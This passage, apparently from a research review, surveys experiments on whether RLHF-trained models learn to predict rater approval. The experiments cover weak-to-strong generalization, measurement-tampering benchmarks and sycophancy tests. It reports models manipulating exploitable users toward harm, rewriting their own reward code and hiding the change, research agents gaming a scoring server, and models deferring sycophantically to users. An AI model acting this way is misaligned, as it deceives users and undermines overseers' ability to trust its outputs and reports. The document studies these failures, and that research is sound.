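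A planted preference can also weaken between the reward model and the final model. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in the feedback data for a particular kind of response when a document contained a trigger. The reward model learned it strongly, with a measured bias of 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the model trained on that reward showed only 0.08 and 0.12. An experimenter who checked only the final model might conclude that it had resisted a bad rater, when in fact little of the bias had reached it.

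*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to showing that a model responds to who is rating it. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described problems to a therapy chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

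So the model's advice depended on who would rate it, as we would expect if it were predicting approval. But the training had directly rewarded this dependence, so a model could learn to encourage users with this kind of background without learning a general aim of pleasing raters. Williams and colleagues report that harmful behavior learned in one setting often appeared in others, which is some evidence of a broader disposition. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behavior, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

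### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's earlier *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested how far such a disposition could spread. It trained a model in a series of environments that each rewarded some kind of cheating. The first rewarded echoing the user's political views, and a later one let the model mark unfinished tasks as done on a checklist. In a final environment, which the researchers never used for training, the model had access to a copy of the code that computed its own reward.

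It rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of them it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Training also generalized between the earlier stages, as a model that had learned flattery went on to falsify the checklist without training on that task.

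Retraining the model not to flatter people made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. This suggests that flattery and tampering had something in common, which could be either an aim of getting reward or a general tendency to cheat. Tampering also fits reward-seeking better than a wish to please anyone, because a model that rewrites the scoring code gets full marks for work that no rater would approve of.

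As in the experiments with documents, the researchers had supplied much of what this behavior required, by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic therefore did not claim that models in everyday use at the time would behave this way. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) later found spread in the opposite direction. Training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy by 22.5%, but they had also trained that model to evade a detector.

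## Testing on cases where the raters are known to be wrong

Planting errors lets experimenters decide exactly what a rater gets wrong. But real raters mostly make mistakes because they don't know enough, and such mistakes may be easier or harder to learn than a planted error such as a fondness for chocolate. To get more natural mistakes, experimenters can use a rater that is less capable than the model it trains. They take questions with an answer key, have the weaker rater label them, and train the model on those labels without showing it the key. They then use the key to find test questions the rater gets wrong, and these serve as the disagreement cases.

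Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version of this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their rater is a small language model, the *weak supervisor*, which trains a larger one, the *strong student*. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor.

### Two ways to score a student

The first measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). It compares the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on the answer key:

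$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the supervisor's labels worked as well as training on the key. The second measure is *agreement with errors*, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats.

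Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions right. Students A and B learn from the supervisor's labels, and a third student learns from the correct answers.

| | Right where supervisor is right (of 700) | Right where supervisor is wrong (of 300) | Accuracy | PGR | Agreement with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 660 | 120 | 78% | 40% | 60% |
| Student B | 600 | 180 | 78% | 40% | 40% |
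| Trained on the key | 670 | 230 | 90% | 100% | 23% |

A and B both recover (78 − 70)/(90 − 70), or 40%, of the gap, but A repeats 180 of the supervisor's errors and B only 120. A agrees with the supervisor on 840 questions, so it matches the labels (84%) more often than the truth (78%). B agrees with the supervisor on only 720, so it matches the truth more often than it matches the labels it learned from (72%). A therefore looks more like a predictor of its supervisor than B does.

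The student trained on the key still repeats 70 of the errors, although it never saw the supervisor's labels, because some questions are hard for both models and any two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same. Only agreement with errors above this baseline is evidence of imitation.

### What the OpenAI experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They finetuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and finetuned a larger model on those labels. They did this for chess puzzles, reward modeling with data used for ChatGPT, and 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering ethical questions.

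Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess, the PGR was near zero for the weakest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

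Reward modeling is the task closest to RLHF, but we can learn less about goodness from it than from the other tasks, because its answer key recorded which reply human raters had preferred. A student that recovered the whole gap would have become better at predicting human approval, whether or not the preferred replies were better.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which on yes/no questions is possible only if the student repeats some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. It first learned the task, then the supervisor's particular mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required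 the correct answers.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students, despite having more capacity to learn them. If training simply made a capable model good at predicting its rater, larger students should have agreed with those errors more. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when finetuning data is limited.

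They also tried to reduce copying directly with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction, even if the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer mistakes. It made smaller students slightly worse. The method relies on the student's own tendencies being better than the labels. If a student already tended to predict what people would say, the same term would strengthen that tendency.

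### Errors that are easy or impossible to imitate

An appendix to the OpenAI paper tests whether it matters how easily a student can imitate the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues took one model's activations on a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on them. The student could use every feature in the activations and the supervisor only some of them, so the student could reproduce anything the supervisor did. They compared three kinds of labels:

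- **Easy to imitate.** The labels came straight from the supervisor. The student did hardly better than the supervisor and copied many of its errors.
- **Impossible to imitate.** The experimenters flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student did much better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.
- **Partly possible to imitate.** The experimenters took a supervisor's labels and flipped some of them at random. The student got back to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It had filtered out the random flips and kept the systematic errors.

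The last result is the most relevant to human raters, who make careless errors and also share misconceptions. With enough data, training would average out the careless errors, but that is no reason to expect it to remove the misconceptions.

In a more extreme test, the team made it trivial for full language models to imitate the supervisor by adding its answer to every question, as in "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students had the same abilities as before and learned from equally inaccurate labels, but they could now fit those labels perfectly by repeating the stated answer, which requires no concept of approval.

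Given these results, a low rate of copied errors has two possible explanations. The student may have learned the task because that was more natural than learning to imitate the supervisor, or it may have been unable to predict the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues warn that the second problem may make their main results too optimistic. Their students had not been trained to predict the outputs of small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human errors could therefore be much easier for those models to imitate than a GPT-2-level model's errors were for GPT-4.

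Their other main caveat is that the students may have seen similar questions, with good answers, in their pretraining text. An experiment with images avoids this problem. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labeled pictures to train a newer model that had previously learned from images without any labels. The newer model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. A model can thus become more accurate than its rater on a task for which it has never seen correct answers, although the experiment doesn't address the worry about imitation.

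### Why students filter some errors and keep others

Theoretical work since then has found a similar pattern in simple mathematical models. In linear regression, according to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student copies its teacher's error one-to-one along the directions it has learned and filters out noise in the other directions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not predict how useful its labels will be, because students inherit the errors they can represent and may lose the others.

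The amount of training matters too. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes students that stop training before they imitate too many of the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the effect of the number of teacher-labeled examples and finds that the student's size also matters once the student is larger than its teacher.

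A student's disagreement with its supervisor might seem to offer a way to measure the gain without an answer key. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reviews a bound of this kind:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon).$$

*Misfit* is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a correction subtracted from it to estimate the student's gain over the teacher. For yes/no questions, misfit is the number of disagreements, and the correction is twice the number of new mistakes. Student A disagrees with its teacher on 160 questions, with 120 improvements and 40 new mistakes, so its correction is 80 and its net gain is 80. Student B disagrees on 280, with 180 improvements and 100 new mistakes, so its correction is 200 and its net gain is also 80. Someone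 without the answer key could count the disagreements but not the new mistakes. Proofs of such bounds often avoid this problem by assuming that the student can represent the true answers.

### What the student knows but doesn't answer

A student that repeats its supervisor's errors may still contain information about the right answers. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on a subset of the language tasks. A probe fitted to correct answers on the original model was right 72% of the time on average, while finetuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. They then finetuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels first and fitted a probe to correct answers afterwards. This probe reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap, and was noticeably more accurate than the answers of students trained on the weak labels.

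So training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's answers still reproduced some of the labels' errors. A model's mistakes on disagreement cases therefore do not show that it no longer represents the truth. But the researchers used correct answers to fit the probe, a simple classifier. Finding the truth this way is easier than finding it from the supervisor's labels alone.

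### When the rater and the model make the same mistakes

A student model can correct only the supervisor's mistakes that it doesn't share. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained models of seven to nine billion parameters on labels from models of one to three billion, using the confidence loss, for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. They then looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on the correct answers got right. The student was right on these questions 71.9% of the time, and wrong on the rest even though it was evidently capable of answering them.

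The student also got 42.2% right on questions where the supervisor was right and the copy trained on the key was wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor had passed on knowledge the student lacked, although some of these answers could be due to chance differences between training runs. If they are right, even a student that recovers the whole gap could still do better.

To compare two models' mistakes, they start from a measure called *error consistency*. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance from their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. Then

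$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

In the earlier example, the chance figure for both A and B is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.612. The observed figure is 0.84 for A and 0.72 for B, so error consistency with the supervisor is 0.59 for A and 0.28 for B. It is 0.24 for the student trained on the key.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this with a measure called CAPA. It replaces the observed agreement with the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. It also adjusts the agreement expected by chance to match.

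Students gained more on tasks where their errors were initially less similar to their supervisors' errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Among 130 public models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. This matters because developers increasingly use AI models as raters. If the rater and the model share a misconception, the model will give the approved wrong answer whether it is trying to please the rater or trying to be right, so the question can't be used to distinguish the two aims.

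Several recent methods try to identify which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is correct, then trains the student only on labels predicted to be correct. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data that share a systematic bias, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. Osooli, Batool and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that this approach can fail when a strong model is confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots.

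### Nearly closing the gap in 2026

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported the largest improvement so far. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed and tested ideas in parallel. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

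One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles the proposals to correct feedback for what the rater believed. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using signs such as the teacher's confidence, and combines the label with the student's initial preference. Another method, which reached 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that could represent the truth, and favors training examples where the teacher's label matches what this direction indicates.

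In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried the error-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

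The 0.97 shows that a student can reach almost its full accuracy from a weak teacher's labels, but not how to find the right method when nobody has the answers. The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and they could learn something about the labels from each score. They also found ways to avoid using the teacher. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to check whether they worked. The team disqualified these entries. A high PGR from such a shortcut would have shown nothing about how the student treats its rater's errors.

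### Training only where raters can be trusted

Developers could avoid flawed labels by training a model only on cases that people judge reliably, hoping it learns a standard that also applies to harder cases. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

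In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more broadly. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They tried 69 such changes. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems chose correctly on 84% of American history questions. Training on easy visual puzzles, written as text, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

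Clymer and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned what it means to follow an instruction by building cases in which obeying the instruction conflicts with things that usually accompany obedience. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer that broke the instruction. They also favored common human misconceptions, and chose accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

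Many of these choices matched a simple rule of preferring the response with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the original language model predicts a text. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. Direct reliance on perplexity doesn't fully explain the match, because models trained on data where the rule worked well were only slightly more likely to repeat its mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training may instead pick out features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable personality. Larger models did better on the ordinary changes of task but, on average, no better on the cases designed to expose such failures.

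Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest changes into a benchmark called GENIES. Their best method, which judges responses by a direction in the model's activations, was close to or below chance on six of them. These failures are evidence against the reward models purely tracking what is good, but they don't show that the models predict approval, since the raters had never rewarded disobedience for $100. Success would also have been ambiguous because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgments.

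### Telling real success from a tampered measurement

Raters often rely on measurements, such as test results or a camera feed, that a model can interfere with. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, provides datasets for testing whether such interference can be detected. Each example has several measurements of one fact. The measurements are always correct in a *trusted* set, but in a larger *untrusted* set they sometimes all give a good result when the truth is bad. Such an example is called a *fake positive*, while one where the results and the truth are both good is a *real positive*. The task is to build a classifier that separates fake positives from real ones without any correct answers for the untrusted set.

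One dataset is a version of the diamond in the vault. Each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. The measurements are the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code that reports the other two measurements. A classifier that has learned to predict the measurements indicates that the diamond is still there, as a human simulator would, while a direct translator would report the theft.

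The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a classifier on the correct answers.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | What is actually at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness and printed description | Whether the diamond is in the vault | Four techniques much better than simple baselines |
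| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find | Whether the AI makes the profit | Best technique better than baselines, far from perfect |
| Text properties | Traits of a rewritten text | Whether the original text met a condition | Best technique better than baselines, well below the comparison classifier |
| Program functions | Whether the tests pass | Whether the function is correct | No technique clearly better than the baselines |

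On the stories, some classifiers fitted only to the trusted set did worse than guessing. They had learned a feature that every good outcome in the trusted set shared, but that was more common among the fakes in the untrusted set.

The technique that did best on the stories uses failed tampering. If someone tampers with only two of three measurements, the three will disagree, and the experimenters can see that without knowing the truth. They train a probe to recognize these inconsistent cases from the model's activations, then apply it to cases where every measurement looks good. A later post by the same group, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalization in full.

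The techniques failed on the dataset of program functions, which is the closest to everyday work. One of its fake positives is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, much as the four-line patch passes a check of the one invoice the customer sent. Roger and colleagues point out that the models they used were poor at predicting even the test results on this dataset, and that it contains no failed tampering for a probe to learn from. They also wrote the tampering into fixed examples. By contrast, a model that lost reward during training whenever a detector caught it might learn to tamper with all the measurements at once, or not at all, and so leave no inconsistent cases.

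## Changing the user's stated opinion and expertise

Experimenters can also test a finished model with prompts alone. In the *paired-prompt* design, they ask the same question twice and change only what the user says about their opinion, identity, authorship or expertise. For the invoice bug, one prompt describes the wrong total, and the other adds that the user thinks the rounding of cents is the cause. If the model names the refunds as the cause in the first answer and the rounding in the second, the user's remark caused the switch. Pairing also controls for difficulty, since both prompts describe the same bug.

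### The first tests

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large-scale version of this experiment in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). As Yang, Zehr and colleagues describe it in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the user gives a short biography that includes some beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, and 50% is neutral. Anthropic's large models agreed strongly with the user even before RLHF, and 1,000 steps of RLHF changed the score by less than 5%.

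Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways.

| What the user says | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That they like or wrote a poem, argument or math solution, or that they dislike it or did not write it | Whether feedback is more positive than with no such remark | More positive for work the user likes or wrote, more negative for work the user dislikes |
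| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Whether the assistant apologizes for a correct answer | Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions |
| That they think a wrong answer is right but are really not sure | Loss of accuracy | Up to 27%, for Llama 2 |
| That a famous poem is by the wrong poet | Whether the analysis repeats the error without correcting it | Frequent |

Sharma and colleagues controlled for ability in the poem test by using only poems that each assistant had attributed correctly when asked. Ignorance therefore can't explain why an assistant discussed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

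### Whether raters reward agreement

These shifts are evidence for approval-prediction only if raters approve of agreement. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

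"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports a test of the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison was biased toward agreement, because the endorsing answer was the best of 4,096 samples and the correction gave no reasons. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

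Crowdworkers without internet access showed a similar pattern, preferring explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's misconception and had no view of their own to flatter, so the endorsing answers must have persuaded them by sounding right.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta also considered whether the user deserved agreement, which the earlier analysis did not. They graded answers in three human preference datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

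| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A goodness-tracking model would also agree with valid claims, so the second row doesn't separate the hypotheses. The third row does, and there the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether sycophancy is what raters approve of therefore depends on which raters supplied the model's training feedback.

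Even a small preference for agreement can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of change depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the starting model's answers. Suppose that model endorses a user's mistake with probability $p$, and that endorsing answers earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the others. If $\eta$ is the strength of optimization, then for small changes

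$$\text{change in } p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\eta = 1$, endorsement rises from 50% to about 60%. If the starting model never endorsed the mistake, endorsement would stay at 0% regardless of the reward gap.

OpenAI saw this kind of change in a product in April 2025, when users complained that an update had made GPT-4o obsequious. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models, and withdrew the update within days. Automated raters can also make models more likely to agree with users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions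 that played those values down.

### Where frontier models stand

Current models still favor the user's stated view, though by very different amounts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. When people asked about a decision and said which option they were leaning toward, every model gave more considerations for that option than against it. Newer models were no better or worse than older ones.

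Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured something narrower, which is how far a model's support for a factual claim moves with the user's attitude. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, ranging from skeptical to credulous, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. AI judges then estimated the probability that each prompt and each answer expressed for the claim. Writing $v$ for the user's probability and $c$ for the model's, they fitted

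$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

separately for each claim. The Pander Score is the average $\beta$ times 100, so a model with a score of 20 moves about a fifth as far as the user does on this scale.

| Model | User asks a question | User assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
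| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% probability when the user is neutral. If the user's wording suggests only 10%, a score of 28 corresponds to a drop to 56%, and a score of 70 to a drop to 33%. With a score of 1, the probability stays at 70%.

All 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered. In one example, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it on the sign. This suggests that, for the invoices, "Fix the rounding error" is a harder test than "Is it the rounding?"

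A model can score near zero on factual claims and still be biased in its advice about decisions, where it can favor the user's option without stating anything false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

In *FIGS* (2026), which tests eight models in longer conversations, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made the opposite failure, needless coldness, more common. GPT-6 Astra's rate of needless coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

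### How much deference is rational

These results are all hard to interpret, mainly because a user's opinion can be evidence. If an accountant who has used the shop's software for years blames the rounding, a model should treat rounding as a more likely cause, whether it predicts approval or tracks what is good.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 70% sure of A before the user says B. If the user is right on such questions with probability $r$, whichever answer is true, Bayes' rule gives

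$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.7(1-r)}{0.7(1-r) + 0.3r}.$$

If the user is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence in A should fall to 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, and the model should switch to B. If the user is right 55% of the time, its confidence in A should be 0.315/0.48, or about 66%, which is only a small change. B becomes the better answer only if the user is right more than 70% of the time. If the model's confidence in A fell to 40% after hearing from this second user, about 26 points of that fall would be excessive, and only this excess could be a sign of approval-seeking.

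A weak source's answer can be stronger evidence when there are more options. Suppose there are ten possible answers and a source is right half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. It names B with probability 0.5 if B is true and 0.5/9 if A is true, so its naming B is 9-to-1 evidence for B over A. A model that had given A 70% and B 10% should prefer B after the source names it.

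In many tests the user is always wrong because the experimenters chose the cases that way. The model doesn't have this information, so even a perfectly rational model would lose some accuracy by giving weight to the user's opinion. A drop of up to 27% after a remark as hesitant as "I'm really not sure" looks excessive, but we can't say by how much without knowing the model's initial confidence.

### Attempts at a correction

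Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate deference to the user from ordinary use of evidence. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end, under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to a named third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the model moves for anyone's opinion, and the difference between the last two shows how much more it moves for the user's.

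They measured both effects in log-odds, the scale of the Pander Score. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion moved the answer by 0.323, and the user's added 0.075. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.083 and 0.069. The smallest Llama model did not respond to the third party's opinion, but the user's moved its answer by 1.163, enough to raise a probability from 70% to 88%. So most of what looked like sycophancy in GPT-4o mini was a response to opinions in general, while in the small Llama model it was specific to the user.

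Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to check the models' conclusions. They asked each model how likely an outcome was and how likely some piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, calculated what the model should conclude, and compared this with its stated conclusion. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, a user's opinion in the same direction usually increased the error. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually reduced the error, by pushing the model toward the right answer for a bad reason. But the calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so it would count justified deference to an expert as an error.

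Another way to check for rational deference is to state how reliable the source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 exam questions that each model could answer, then added a claim that a particular wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. They followed an expert or textbook far more often than the user, and when the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, they more often sided with the source. However, they followed the user somewhat more than a friend or stranger whose answer the user passed on.

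An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), found that the user's stated expertise mattered much less. The models it tested agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model. This is hard to explain as rational deference, which should depend heavily on expertise. The two studies may differ because frontier models weigh sources better, or because a user's description of their own level influences models less than a professor's title does.

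Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then tested the effect of approval more directly. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private factual grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. A control task tested whether the models could use the information about who would see the answer. The models had to choose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number of points either way.

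They conclude that factual sycophancy mostly comes from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence. On exam questions, this seems more plausible to me than a bid for the user's approval. But the test has a weakness, because both sets of instructions said that only correctness affected the score, which may have removed the incentive to please anyone.

The same experiments show why a low sycophancy score can mislead. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, including on questions where changing the answer would have been right, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's low score may just reflect a general tendency to keep its answers. In two smaller open models, removing weights to reduce deference to users also made the models less likely to accept correct information from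 reliable sources.

Neither study includes the full calculation in the 70% example. Experimenters could test it by asking for the model's confidence, telling it that the user disagrees and has been right on 55% of similar two-option questions, and asking again. They could then repeat the test with the same opinion and record attributed to a stranger. A fall well below 66% in both cases would suggest that the model uses evidence poorly, while a fall below 66% only for the user would be better evidence of approval-seeking.

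### Remarks that carry no evidence

Experimenters can avoid most of this arithmetic by changing something that has little or no bearing on the right answer, such as who wrote the work. A proof is no more valid because the user wrote it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised work more if the user claimed to have written it, although the claim gave them almost no reason to revise their assessment. They may still have had a reason to change their tone, as a kind teacher would, and the study measured how positive the feedback sounded. Asking for a numerical grade, or for the first invalid step in the proof, would separate kindness from a change of judgment.

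On questions of taste and value, a user's preference gives little evidence about which answer is better. A preference for sad poems doesn't show that sad poems are better, but it is relevant to which poem to recommend to that user, so a model that tracks what is good should sometimes follow the user's taste. A cleaner test uses a question where the user's preference should make no difference, such as who behaved worse in a quarrel.

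ELEPHANT, one of three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, contains 1,591 such pairs. The first version in each pair is a forum post in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong, and the community sided with that person. The second version tells the story from the other party's side. If a model says the narrator was not in the wrong in both versions, its verdict depends on who is telling the story.

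A third approach is to vary whether the user could catch a mistake. Someone who knows little about a subject may approve of a popular misconception that an expert would reject. Which answer is true does not depend on the user's education, so a model that tracks what is good should be equally accurate for both users, while a model that predicts approval should give the novice more misconceptions.

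Perez and colleagues (2022) described users to models as "very educated" or "very uneducated" and asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models answered less accurately when the user was described as very uneducated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) that the experiment had no baseline without a biography, so we can't tell whether the models did worse for one group or better for the other.

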